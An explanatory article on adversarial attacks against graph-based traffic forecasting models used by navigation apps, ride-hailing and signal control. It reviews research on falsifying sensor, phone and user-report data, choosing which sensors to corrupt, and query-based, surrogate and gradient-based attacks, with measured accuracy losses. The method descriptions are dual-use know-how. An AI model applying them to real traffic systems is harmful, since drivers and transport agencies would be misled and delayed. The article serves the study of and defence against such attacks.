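# Attacks on traffic forecasts: how false data misleads navigation, dispatch and traffic control, and where it does the most damage

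## How are traffic forecasts made, and who acts on them?

A traffic forecast predicts how fast vehicles will move along a road, or how many will pass, over the next few minutes to an hour. Navigation apps use forecasts to estimate arrival times and compare routes, ride-hailing companies use them to dispatch drivers and set fares, and control centres use them to manage signals and freeways. The forecasts are based on data from sensors in the pavement, from phones and vehicles in traffic, and from people who report what they see. An attack on a traffic forecast falsifies some of this data to cause errors in the forecast or in the driving that follows from it.

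Traffic readings become driving decisions in a few steps. Suppose a car crosses a sensor under a freeway lane at five in the afternoon, doing 30 miles per hour where 60 is usual. A computer averages its speed with those of the other cars in the same five minutes. That average is one input to a forecaster, a model that uses recent traffic readings to predict speeds or flows for the next few minutes to an hour. In this case, it predicts speeds at five-minute intervals from 5:05 to 6:00. Routing software converts the speeds into travel times and compares two ways home, and one driver leaves the freeway an exit early as a result. If the slow readings were false, the driver can end up on the wrong road even when every later step works correctly.

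### Who can alter the readings

The most common fixed sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of wire in the pavement that detects the metal of vehicles above it. California's freeways have nearly 40,000 detectors, according to Caltrans' *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, the state transport department's description of an archive that many forecasting studies use. Some are side-fire radars and magnetometers, according to the survey *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021). To falsify a reading, an attacker must reach the sensor or get into the network behind it. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, therefore calls it implausible that an attacker could rewrite 20% of a city's sensors, and assumes access to only a few. Zhang also cites three security studies on electromagnetic interference that can fabricate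 or mask a detection without contact, though judging by their titles, none is about road loops. As for the network, *Secure Traffic Lights* (2020), which describes an attack that replays loop readings, says most smart signal control was added to older infrastructure built without security in mind.

Consumer services depend more on probe data, which are positions and speeds reported by phones or vehicles moving in traffic. In the documentation for its road-data product, Google calls aggregated data from Google Maps its most critical source. Google Maps takes in over 5 million traffic updates a second, according to *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026). *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) reports that Uber receives a position from each trip about every four seconds and matches it to a map of around 100 million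 road segments. Anyone who holds a phone or has broken into it can tamper with the data it sends. *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) points out that users' phones are far easier to hack than the company's server. One person can also use many phones. An artist with 99 phones in a handcart made Google Maps show an empty street as jammed. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for an attack in which one attacker poses as many independent users or vehicles.

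Connected vehicles send their position and speed by radio to roadside units, which pass the data on to signal controllers or a control centre. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) lists three places to attack: the roadside equipment, the control centre and the vehicles. An attacker with access to the roadside equipment or the centre can set the signals directly, but one who controls only a vehicle has to send false data and hope that the signal logic responds.

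User reports are the easiest input to fake, because anybody with the app can file one. According to Daniel, drivers send Google Maps more than 10 million reports a day about crashes, roadworks and other disruptions. Official closure feeds carry more weight, and fewer people handle them. Transport departments and other partners submit them, so a false entry requires either a partner's mistake or access to a partner's account.

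### Traffic now, traffic soon, and whether the road is open

A navigation screen combines an estimate of current traffic with a forecast. The estimate, which the app draws as green or red lines, rests mainly on live probe data. The forecast predicts the speed on a road when the driver will reach it, and also draws on historical data. In 2020, Google gave the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where vehicles typically travel at 65 mph between six and seven in the morning but at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. According to Google's documentation, predictions for nearby road segments use live data, while those for more distant segments rely more heavily on historical patterns. A fake jam on the 280 at six in the morning could therefore turn the line red but have much less effect on the forecast for seven.

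A road's status is either open or closed, while the other two products are speeds. On Waze, the navigation app that Google owns, an active closure removes the segment from routing, whereas a slow segment only makes a route longer. Volunteer map editors, partner organisations, staff, drivers and automatic detection can each set a closure, and any other source overrides a driver's report when the two conflict. A driver's report at first changes only that driver's own route. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, the closure appears on the map once more users report it. Waze then checks it against probe data, suspending the closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the segment within a short time and restoring it when very few do. Creating a false closure, meaning a report that an open road is shut, therefore requires different methods from creating a false slowdown, and an experiment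 on one is weak evidence about the other.

### The forecasting task

Researchers pose the forecasting problem in much the same form that Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, used. The road network becomes a sensor graph G = (V, E), in which V is a set of N nodes, each a sensor or a road segment, and E is the set of connections between them. The history window X holds the last T_in readings at every node. With F features per reading, such as speed and time of day, X is an array of N × F × T_in numbers. The forecaster is a function f with adjustable parameters:

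Ŷ = f(X; G)

The model outputs an array Ŷ of N × T_out predicted speeds or flows, and training adjusts the model's parameters until Ŷ is close to the recorded values Y. Benchmarks usually use 12 five-minute steps of history to predict the next 12, so the model forecasts an hour of traffic from the previous hour. For a network of 207 sensors, that means 2,484 input speeds and 2,484 predicted speeds.

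A graph-based forecaster is a neural network that predicts each node's traffic from its own history and that of connected nodes. The connections depend on distance along the road. Li and colleagues give the edge between two sensors the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the road distance between them and σ is the standard deviation of these distances, and they drop the edge if d exceeds a cutoff. Sensors on opposite sides of a freeway may be a few metres apart but far apart on the graph, which is appropriate because traffic can be slow in one direction and flow freely in the other. Because the forecaster uses data from connected nodes, a false reading at one node can also affect its neighbours' forecasts.

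Three public data sets recur in the attack studies:

| Data set | Sensors | Area | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 207 | Los Angeles County | speed, in mph |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | San Francisco Bay Area | speed, in mph |
| PeMS-D4 | 307 | San Francisco Bay Area | flow, in vehicles per five minutes |

Forecasters compete on mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predicted and true values. If three nodes have true speeds of 60, 55 and 30 mph and predictions of 58, 56 and 36 mph, the gaps are 2, 1 and 6 mph, and the MAE is 3 mph. If a false reading pushes the third prediction up to 60 mph, its gap grows to 30 mph and the MAE rises to 11 mph. In a network of 207 nodes, the same extra 24 mph at one node would add about 0.12 mph to the network-wide error, the forecast error averaged over every node. An attacker can therefore greatly distort the forecast for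 a target corridor, the few connected road segments whose forecast they want to change, without moving that average much.

On the METR-LA dataset, the 2017 model by Li and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 2.77 mph when forecasting 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 mph at an hour. A historical average, which uses no live readings, had an error of 4.16 mph at any horizon. Accurate live readings therefore reduced the error by about 1.4 mph at 15 minutes and by less than 0.6 mph at an hour. False readings can increase the error by more than that, making the model less accurate than one that uses no live data.

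METR-LA contains four months of highway loop data from 2012, and all three benchmarks cover a few hundred fixed sensors each. Results on them therefore apply best to freeways that an agency monitors with loops, and less well to a service that merges data from millions of phones on city streets.

### Google Maps' arrival-time model

Outside the benchmarks, Google Maps uses a graph network to estimate how long a route will take. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) announced the network, and *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) described it in detail. The network does not choose the route, which another system proposes.

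Its unit is the supersegment, a chain of about 20 connected road segments, each about 50 to 100 metres long, that follows a common path of traffic. The inputs for each segment include live speeds in 17 two-minute windows before the prediction, and historical speeds for that time of day and day of the week, averaged over the past 17 weeks. The model predicts the travel time across the whole supersegment for a driver who enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.

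The software times a trip one supersegment at a time, in order along the route. If the first takes four minutes, the driver will enter the second at minute four, so the software interpolates between the second supersegment's predicted travel times for entering now and for entering in ten minutes. If those are five and seven minutes, a straight-line interpolation gives 5.8 minutes. A false slowdown on the first supersegment would therefore also shift the predicted time at which the driver reaches each later one.

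Google computes these predictions in advance and keeps them in a lookup table. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tested refreshing the table every 15 seconds and found no measurable loss when they lengthened the interval to two minutes. The table covered about 1 million supersegments, mostly freeways, major arterials and popular shortcuts, while simpler models handled the quieter streets. In cities like Sydney, the new model cut the share of badly wrong arrival estimates by more than 40%.

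The paper's comparisons also indicate that false live data would most affect forecasts for the next few minutes. For New York trips starting at once, estimates from live speeds alone had a typical error of 42 seconds per supersegment (a root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily than MAE), against 48 seconds for historical speeds alone. For trips starting an hour later, the error was 70 seconds with live speeds and 52 with historical ones. A well-trained model should therefore rely on live readings for the next few minutes and on historical speeds after that. Historical averages are also harder to corrupt quickly, because if the 17 weeks count equally, one Tuesday of false data makes up only a seventeenth of the Tuesday average. These comparisons don't test the model against an attacker, and Google has good reason not to publish such a test.

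*How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* (Ahmadian, 2025) describes separate arrival times for carpool lanes, with models trained on travel times that Google infers from past trips. Accuracy improved by 75% for drivers who use the feature. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) presents tools for transport agencies, and Daniel's post gives the current volume of data. None of these three later Google publications describes a replacement for the 2021 architecture, so it is unclear how much of that architecture is still in use.

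### Who acts on a forecast, and how fast

Zhu and colleagues name four users of traffic forecasts. A navigation app compares routes when the driver asks and again as conditions change, but the driver chooses which one to take. Anything that enters the lookup table can reach many drivers within minutes.

Connected vehicles plan routes with information from roadside units or the control centre. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who corrupts some of the roadside units could speed up one group of vehicles while slowing the rest.

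Ride-hailing platforms act on forecasts more often and for more purposes. Uber's system forecasts the travel time of every road segment every five minutes, up to three hours ahead, and answers around 2 million requests a second. Routes, arrival times, fares and the directions to drivers depend on these forecasts. Drivers supply the data and also earn money from the decisions based on it. Zhu and colleagues imagine drivers who agree to report false positions and speeds to receive more orders and emptier roads.

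Signal controllers respond within seconds or minutes to the vehicles they detect, and some combine current measurements with predicted ones. Planners work over weeks or months. Many of their models assume user equilibrium, in which no driver can shorten a trip by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. This assumption requires drivers to know roughly how long each route takes. Phone data now reach planners too. Arora and Kuznetsov describe city-wide simulations that Google calibrates with aggregated speeds and travel times so that agencies can test signal timings and evacuation plans.

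### What the attacker touches and knows

A run-time attack, also called evasion, falsifies the readings that a trained model receives. A training-time attack, or poisoning, falsifies the data engineers use to train or calibrate the model. A run-time attack ends when the false readings stop, but a poisoned model can keep making errors even on accurate readings. The two kinds of attack can overlap in a live service. Uber retrains its forecaster weekly and continuously corrects its output against the latest observed trips, so a batch of false trips could in principle enter through the live inputs, the correction and the next training run.

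The other main variable is how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and in a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Google and Uber have published designs but not parameters, so an outsider who has read them could mount a grey-box attack. Such an attacker can train a stand-in for the real model, called a surrogate model, on public data and use it to design false inputs that also work on the real one. Zhang treats white-box results as an upper bound on what real attackers could do, which seems right.

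Every experiment also sets a perturbation budget, the limit on how many nodes the attacker may falsify and by how much. Many studies cap the change to each reading at a small fixed amount, a practice taken from image recognition, where people must not notice the alteration. Zhang objects that an attacker who controls a road sensor can make it report any plausible value.

### Forecast error, wrong decision, real delay

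Suppose the freeway home takes 20 minutes and the side road takes 26. If false data raise the freeway's forecast to 24 minutes, the four-minute error doesn't change the app's recommendation, because the freeway still looks faster. If they raise the forecast to 28, the app recommends the side road, and a driver who takes it loses six minutes. If a thousand drivers get the same advice, the side road slows down for them and for everyone already on it, while the freeway empties. The total delay then depends on how much spare capacity each road has, which the forecast error doesn't measure.

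Even without an attack, better forecasts can make the outputs that depend on them worse. When Uber's engineers deployed more informative segment forecasts and retrained the arrival-time models that used them, the final arrival-time predictions got worse. Cirit and colleagues traced the problem to small systematic errors that drifted during the week after each retraining and added up over a trip.

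It is fairly well established that changing the inputs to routing software can move real traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in ten US cities in which Google changed the weights its routing software assigned to roughly 100 congested road segments per city, on alternating days over six months. Under 2% of trips received a different route recommendation, and median speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. These figures don't estimate the harm an attacker could do, because Google was trying to improve traffic, could change the weights directly and steered drivers only to alternatives of similar length.

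Most attack studies measure only the error in the forecast. Their benchmark data are recordings, and drivers in a recording can't change route in response to a false forecast.

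## How does one false reading spread through a forecasting model, and how much accuracy does it cost?

A graph-based forecaster combines each node's readings with those of its neighbours, and it processes false readings the same way as true ones. Suppose traffic is moving at 60 mph on three consecutive road segments, A, B and C, and each layer of the forecaster simply replaces a node's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values. When every sensor is accurate, every value stays at 60. Now suppose the sensor on A reports 30.

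| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speed | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| After one layer | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| After two layers | 47.5 | 51.7 | 55 |

In the first layer, A averages 30 and 60 to get 45, while B averages 30, 60 and 60 to get 50. C's only neighbour is B, whose reading was correct, so C stays at 60. In the second layer, C averages 60 with B's 50 and drops to 55, although the sensors on B and C both gave correct readings. A fourth segment beyond C would stay at 60 until a third layer.

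Averaging also reduces the error at A from 30 mph too low to 12.5 mph too low, because A's false reading is averaged with B's true one. The size of the error also depends on where the false reading is. If B's sensor, rather than A's, reports 30 mph, the values after two layers are 47.5, 46.7 and 47.5 mph, and the average error over the three segments is 12.8 mph instead of 8.6.

Real forecasters learn how to weight the values they combine. A standard layer computes

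H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

where H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the values at every node after l layers, Â holds the strengths of the connections (including each node's connection to itself), W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights that training has set, and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The learned weights can shrink an error or magnify it, so the plain averages above show where an error can go but not how large it will be when it gets there.

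### How far an error can travel

Zhu and colleagues proved that in a network with L such layers, a false reading affects only nodes within L hops, where a hop is one connection on the sensor graph. Their limit on the change in a node's forecast depends on the Lth power of Â, whose entry for two nodes is zero unless a path of at most L connections joins them. They say most graph-convolution models for traffic have at most three layers. When they falsified a single node in three such models, the forecasts changed mainly at that node and within one or two hops of it.

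A false reading can still reach many sensors in a few hops. In the Los Angeles data, the average sensor is connected to 14 others in a network of 207, so one hop reaches about 7% of the other sensors.

The proof also applies only to models with a fixed graph and one pass through the layers. *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecaster that many attack studies have since targeted. Each of its eight layers gathers values from up to two hops away, so an error can travel 16 hops on the road graph alone. Many other models forecast one step at a time and feed each prediction back in as if it were a reading. An error can then spread L hops in the first five-minute forecast and another L in each one after it, so the limit for a 15-minute forecast is 3L hops.

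Learned graphs remove the limit altogether. Graph WaveNet adds a second set of connections that training derives from the data:

Ã = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ))

E₁ and E₂ hold ten learned numbers for each node, and their product gives every pair of nodes a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Softmax gives even a zero score some weight, so every node is one hop from every other, though the connection is often very weak. Attention across all nodes, which computes a new weight for each pair from the current data, has the same effect. When Wu and colleagues inspected their model's learned connections for Los Angeles, they found that some nodes influenced most of the others. One of these was near an intersection of several main roads, and a node with little influence was on a single road.

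A designer could stop errors from spreading by removing the connections between nodes, but the forecasts would get worse. Without connections, Graph WaveNet's mean absolute error, averaged over the hour, was 3.58 mph on METR-LA and 1.80 mph on PEMS-BAY. With both the road graph and the learned graph, it was 3.04 and 1.58 mph. An operator with reliable sensors therefore has good reason to keep the connections.

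### One sensor in two hundred

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much damage a single falsified sensor can do. They attacked three forecasters, including Graph WaveNet, on a network of 200 Californian detectors. The attack was white-box and could change the chosen sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h, a variation common in real traffic.

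An attacker can't directly maximise the forecast error, because it depends on future speeds that nobody knows yet. One study instead pushed the forecast towards the opposite of current conditions, aiming for the lowest speed in the data where traffic was moving freely and the highest where it was slow. To find the most damaging sensor, the study counted how many forecasts moved more than 5 km/h from the truth when it falsified each candidate sensor. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and filters candidates, found the same sensor as an exhaustive search of all 200 in about 40% less time.

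Falsifying that sensor raised the network's average percentage error by 15% to 17%, depending on the model. An average error of 5%, for example, would rise to a little under 6%. At 17 to 22 of the 200 sensors, however, the error rose by more than 30%. Random noise of the same size at the same sensor raised the average error by only about 2%, so a faulty sensor is probably much less harmful than one with deliberately designed false readings.

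On a smaller Los Angeles network, with a limit of 20 km/h, the forecast error rose by at least 5% at about 90 of the 100 sensors. This held for the two models with fixed road graphs and for Graph WaveNet. All the forecasts were for 15 minutes ahead, and the study focused on models that feed their predictions back in, which may explain how one sensor affected nearly the whole network.

### Old readings can count for more than new ones

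A false reading doesn't vanish from the model when the next true one arrives. With a history window of 12 five-minute steps, it remains an input to every forecast for an hour. Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues (2025), in *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, worked out a limit on how strongly a reading at node u, taken i steps ago, can influence the result at node v:

influence ≤ (size of the model's weights) × (Sᵐ)ᵤᵥ × (Rⁿ)ᵢ₀

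Here m is the number of layers that combine nodes, and n is the number that combine time steps. The middle factor adds up the weighted routes from u to v through the graph. The last factor counts the routes through time from the old reading to the present. If either of these factors is zero, the reading has no influence.

A reading usually has less influence on more distant parts of the graph, especially where many nodes connect through a narrow bottleneck. But in convolutional models, which combine each value with the few before it, older readings can have more influence than recent ones. If a model has six layers and each combines a value with the one just before it, the latest reading has one route to the output, the reading before it has six, the one before that has 15, and the next has 20. Marisca and colleagues proved that as layers are added, the routes from older readings increasingly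 outnumber those from recent ones. In one of their tests, standard convolutional networks with more than five layers failed to repeat the last of 16 numbers.

The number of routes sets only an upper limit on a reading's influence, and training can compensate by giving recent readings larger weights. Rebalancing the routes in forecasters for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY changed the errors by 0.03 mph or less, so the imbalance seems to matter little for accuracy with an hour of history. The experiments didn't include attacks, so we don't know whether a false reading from half an hour ago could do more harm than a new one.

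### Finding the weak points with queries alone

Zhu and colleagues tried to shift forecasts across a whole network toward congestion that wasn't there, by falsifying data at a few nodes and without knowing the model's internals. They attacked three forecasters, ST-GCN, T-GCN and A3T-GCN, each of which predicted speeds five minutes ahead from the previous hour. They used a week of speeds from the 207 Los Angeles detectors and a month of speeds from 179 roads in Hong Kong.

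The method relies on estimated gradients. A gradient describes how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. An attacker who knows the model can calculate it directly, while an outsider can estimate it from pairs of queries. The outsider nudges each falsified reading up or down at random, records the forecast, then reverses every nudge and records the forecast again. Comparing the two forecasts shows which set of nudges lowers the predicted speeds, and the attacker moves the readings a little in that direction before trying again.

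To choose the nodes, the researchers first ran a short version of this attack with every node falsified and recorded how far each node's forecast moved. Each node had a cost, and the attacker had a total budget. A greedy rule then repeatedly added the node with the largest estimated effect per unit of cost until the budget ran out. The selected nodes were scattered across the city because each node affects mainly its own surroundings.

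The results below are average changes in predicted speed over the whole network, in km/h, for a budget of 50. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, scores a node highly when other well-connected nodes link to it.

| How the attacker chose nodes | LA, ST-GCN | LA, T-GCN | LA, A3T-GCN | HK, ST-GCN | HK, T-GCN | HK, A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most connections | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.30 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
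| At random | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| PageRank per unit of cost | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| Estimated effect per unit of cost | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

In Los Angeles, the full method changed A3T-GCN's speed predictions by 12.74 km/h on average, compared with 1.86 km/h when the attacker chose nodes at random. The average speed in that data was 58 km/h. In Hong Kong, an attacker who knew only the graph and chose nodes by PageRank did about as well as one who queried the model.

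These figures depend heavily on how the experiment limited the attack. Its budget of 50 capped the attacked nodes' total number of connections, and a node averages 14 connections in Los Angeles but 2 in Hong Kong. The budget therefore covered three or four average sensors in Los Angeles, under 2% of the network, but 25 average roads in Hong Kong, or 14% of it. Zhu and colleagues suggested that Hong Kong's forecasts were more fragile because traffic there changes drastically within a day, but the budget may explain much of the difference. When the attacked nodes were chosen at random, the shift for A3T-GCN was 11 times as large in Hong Kong as in Los Angeles. Dividing by the approximate number of attacked nodes leaves about 0.8 km/h per node in Hong Kong and 0.5 in Los Angeles, and for T-GCN the two cities come out almost equal. This correction is rough because the effects of several false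 nodes don't simply add up, but it removes most of the gap.

The same cost rule makes the methods harder to compare. The nodes with the most connections cost the most, so an attacker who chose them could buy very few, which probably explains the poor results in the top row. The greedy rule favours low-cost nodes and probably selected more of them than random selection did. Some of the difference between 12.74 and 1.86 km/h may therefore come from the number of false sensors rather than from better locations.

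Query access is a strong assumption too. Each attack ran for 30,000 rounds with two queries per round, and every query submitted a complete set of invented readings. To finish within one five-minute interval, an attacker would need to send 200 queries a second. A navigation app bases its forecasts on the traffic it has measured and doesn't let users submit a hypothetical set of readings for a whole city. The attacker could also cut a falsified reading to zero or raise it by half, so the false speeds didn't have to look normal.

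Some of the models differed more than their designs would suggest. A3T-GCN's forecasts shifted the most in both cities under the full attack, and Zhu and colleagues suggested that this was because its attention layers strengthen the connections between nodes. That explanation is doubtful, because the model's attention weighs moments in time, not roads. Zhu and colleagues also retrained the models with dropout, which randomly discards some inputs during training. In Los Angeles, this reduced the shift for A3T-GCN from 12.74 to 3.07 km/h, but the model's accuracy without an attack fell from 89% to 73%. In Hong Kong, the shift grew from 32.86 to 41.77 km/h. The 2023 journal version of the study extended the experiments to four cities.

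### How much does the choice of sensor matter?

The evidence on this is mixed. In the one-sensor experiment by Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, location mattered a lot. With one model, ST-GCN, falsifying the most damaging sensor raised the average error by 15.2%, while falsifying the sensor with the most connections raised it by only 4.5%. They suggest that true readings from many neighbours protect a well-connected sensor, as B's reading partly protected A in the three-segment example.

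Zhang found nearly the reverse in 2026, in an experiment that falsified five sensors and measured the error only at the targets. Falsifying the sensors with the most connections caused the largest error in three of four tests. With the same ST-GCN on METR-LA, the error was 40.2 mph for the best-connected sensors and 29.7 mph for random ones. With Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, random sensors caused the larger error, at 7.0 mph against 5.2. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a sensor that is good for shifting a few chosen forecasts may not be good for spreading errors across a network. A transport agency that guards only the best-connected sensors could therefore leave other damaging sensors exposed.

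### A tenth of the sensors

The most cited numbers come from *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022). Its three-part attack falsified readings at 10% of the nodes, or about 32 sensors in the PEMS-BAY dataset. In the main experiment, the attacker knew the model but not the future speeds.

The attacker doesn't have the future speeds, so it uses the model's own forecasts, with a little random noise added, as surrogate labels. The attack tries to push the new forecast away from these labels. The attacker then calculates each node's saliency, which measures how strongly the forecast error responds to small changes in that node's readings, and selects the 10% of nodes with the highest saliency. The selection can change from moment to moment as traffic changes.

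The last part is projected gradient descent, a standard way of designing false inputs. At each step, the attacker moves every falsified reading by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the error, and then pulls back any reading that has gone beyond the permitted range:

X′ ← clip(X′ + α · sign(∇ℓ) · S)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, α is the step size, and S is 1 for a selected node and 0 for any other. They used five steps of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (the lowest speed) to 1 (the highest), with a limit of 0.5, so an attacker could change a reading by half the scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 80 mph, a sensor on a freeway where traffic was moving at 65 mph could report 25. A traffic engineer would notice a change that large if it appeared at one sensor and not at the next, although the paper describes the limit as imperceptible to humans.

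With this attack, Graph WaveNet's MAE on PEMS-BAY rose from 1.975 to 6.13 mph for forecasts an hour ahead. The abstract describes this as a performance degradation of up to 67.8%, which sounds like an error that grew by two-thirds. The calculation divides the increase by the error after the attack:

(6.13 − 1.975) / 6.13 = 67.8%

The error slightly more than tripled, an increase of about 210% over the original error. On the paper's measure, no attack could reach 100%, however bad the forecasts became.

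Choosing the sensors carefully added little to the error. Falsifying random sensors, with the rest of the method unchanged, still raised the error to 5.90 mph, about 94% of the full increase. Falsifying the chosen sensors with readings that an ordinary method had designed for the whole network raised it to only 4.60 mph. Against this model, anyone able to control 32 sensors could do most of the damage without knowing which ones were best to attack.

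The choice mattered much more for some other forecasters. The next table gives the MAE on PEMS-BAY, in mph, for the more damaging of two ways to generate false readings.

| Forecaster | No attack | Random nodes | Nodes with high saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 5.36 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 6.05 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.77 | 16.03 |

The random attacks in this table used the ordinary method of generating readings, so the table exaggerates the advantage of choosing which nodes to attack. For Graph WaveNet, the like-for-like figure is the 5.90 above. But the difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap as large as MTGNN's. The experiments don't establish the cause, but MTGNN learns all its connections from data, without a road map, so a few nodes may have gained influence over most of the network. Graph WaveNet also learns connections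 but combines them with the road graph, which might spread influence more evenly.

The attack had far less effect on METR-LA, where it raised the error from 6.35 to 7.94 mph, an increase of a quarter. Attacking random nodes raised it to 7.71 or 7.89 mph, depending on how the attack generated the false readings, so choosing the nodes added very little. The error before the attack was oddly high, since Wu and colleagues reported 3.53 mph for the same model, data set and horizon. They excluded missing readings from training and testing, and the gap may be due to the two studies handling these readings differently. Whatever the reason, the forecaster in the Los Angeles test was already performing poorly before the attack.

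The error on PEMS-BAY rose by 3.0 mph for forecasts five minutes ahead and by 4.2 mph for forecasts an hour ahead. The proportional increase was larger at five minutes, where the error roughly quadrupled from 0.95 to 3.95 mph, than at an hour, where it tripled. Google's arrival-time model can rely on historical speeds for later forecasts, but Graph WaveNet receives an hour of readings and no weekly averages, so its hour-ahead forecast depends on the same false data as its five-minute forecast.

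A network-wide average can't show how much of the damage spread beyond the falsified sensors. If none had spread, the forecast for each of the 32 falsified sensors would have been off by another 42 mph. An illustration in the same paper gives some indication of the spread. With 10% of the Bay Area sensors falsified, the accuracy loss in the morning peak was 60% for those sensors and up to 47% for their neighbours. If these percentages are also calculated by dividing the increase in error by the error under attack, the error for the worst-affected neighbours nearly doubled.

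### A mathematical ceiling that is far too high

Liu, Liu and Jiang also derived an upper bound on the change an attack can cause:

‖Z − Z′‖² ≤ (λβC)²ᴸ ε² η

Z and Z′ are the outputs of the model's last layer before and after the attack, and the left side adds up the squared changes over all nodes. On the right, λ limits the size of the learned weights, β limits how steeply the activation function rises, C is the largest number of neighbours any node has, and L is the number of layers. ε is the limit on the change to each node, and η is the number of falsified nodes.

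In the three-segment example, the bound is about 17 times the actual change. Plain averaging has λ = β = 1, and segment B averages three values, so C = 3. With two layers and one false sensor that changes its reading by 30 mph, the right side is 3⁴ × 30² = 72,900, whose square root is 270 mph. The actual changes after two layers were 12.5, 8.3 and 5 mph, which combine to 15.8 mph.

The bound becomes looser as the network grows. Suppose a network like PEMS-BAY, with 325 nodes, has three layers, at most ten neighbours per node and weights that neither shrink nor magnify their inputs. If 32 sensors are false and each reading can change by at most half the speed scale, the right side is 8 million. Even if the attack moved every forecast in the network from one end of the scale to the other, the left side would be only 325.

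The derivation is valid, but it assumes that every node has the maximum number of neighbours and receives their errors at full strength. In a model that averages across neighbours, a node with ten neighbours gives each of them only about a tenth of the weight. The bound correctly implies that more false sensors and larger changes allow more damage, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular network is safe. Unlike this bound, the limits from Zhu and colleagues and from Marisca and colleagues account for which nodes are connected, so they can show that some sensors have no effect on a given forecast.

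### Attacking through a stand-in model

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, Poudel and Li (2021) tested a surrogate-based attack using hourly traffic flows from 150 Los Angeles sensors. They submitted 9,157 sets of readings to each target model and trained a surrogate to imitate its forecasts. The surrogate, an adapted image-recognition network, had no sensor graph. They then used the surrogate to design false readings for another 2,616 cases and fed those readings to the target.

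They changed readings across the whole network by up to 0.2 standard deviations each. The attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang made much larger changes at far fewer sensors. The table gives the root mean squared error for the stronger of their two methods.

| Forecaster | Before the attack | After the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN (learned graph) | 530 | 670 | 26% |
| DCRNN (road graph) | 770 | 1,186 | 54% |
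| Linear regression | 1,870 | 1,917 | 2.5% |
| Historical average | 935 | 935 | 0 |

These percentages are relative to the error before the attack, so they aren't comparable with the 67.8% above. Calculated the same way as that figure, DCRNN's 54% would be 35%. The stronger method was also simpler, taking a single step in the direction of the gradient. A version with ten smaller steps stayed closer to the true readings and raised DCRNN's error by 32%.

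Poudel and Li correctly conclude that the traditional models are more robust, though this doesn't necessarily make them better forecasters. The historical average ignores live readings, so false ones can't affect it, but it also can't respond to a real crash. Linear regression was so inaccurate before the attack that it had little accuracy to lose, and both neural networks were still far more accurate than it was even after the attack. The historical average is a more useful comparison, because DCRNN did worse than it under attack while GCGRNN still did better. An operator who suspected an attack would therefore have gained accuracy by switching from DCRNN to historical averages, but lost accuracy by switching from GCGRNN.

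The study's forecasts ran up to 12 hours ahead in hourly steps, so the figures may not apply to the five-minute forecasts that navigation depends on. The attacker could also query the target at will. An attacker who could only watch a service's published hourly forecasts would need more than a year to collect 9,157 examples.

Liu, Liu and Jiang ran a closer test for short-term forecasts. They designed false readings on a different forecaster, STAWNET, and used them against Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY. The error rose from 1.98 to 4.56 mph, compared with 6.47 mph in a white-box attack that also used the true future speeds. Keeping the model secret therefore reduced the damage, but the error still more than doubled. Attacking random sensors again raised the error nearly as much, to 4.24 mph.

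### What the early experiments assumed

These attacks date from 2021 and 2022, and they mainly showed that accurate forecasters could fail badly on falsified inputs. The attacker had large advantages: control of at least a tenth of the sensors, unlimited queries, or full knowledge of the model. Most of the attacks also aimed to damage the whole network. Zhu and colleagues considered this the practical goal because they cared more about the system's overall performance than about any single node.

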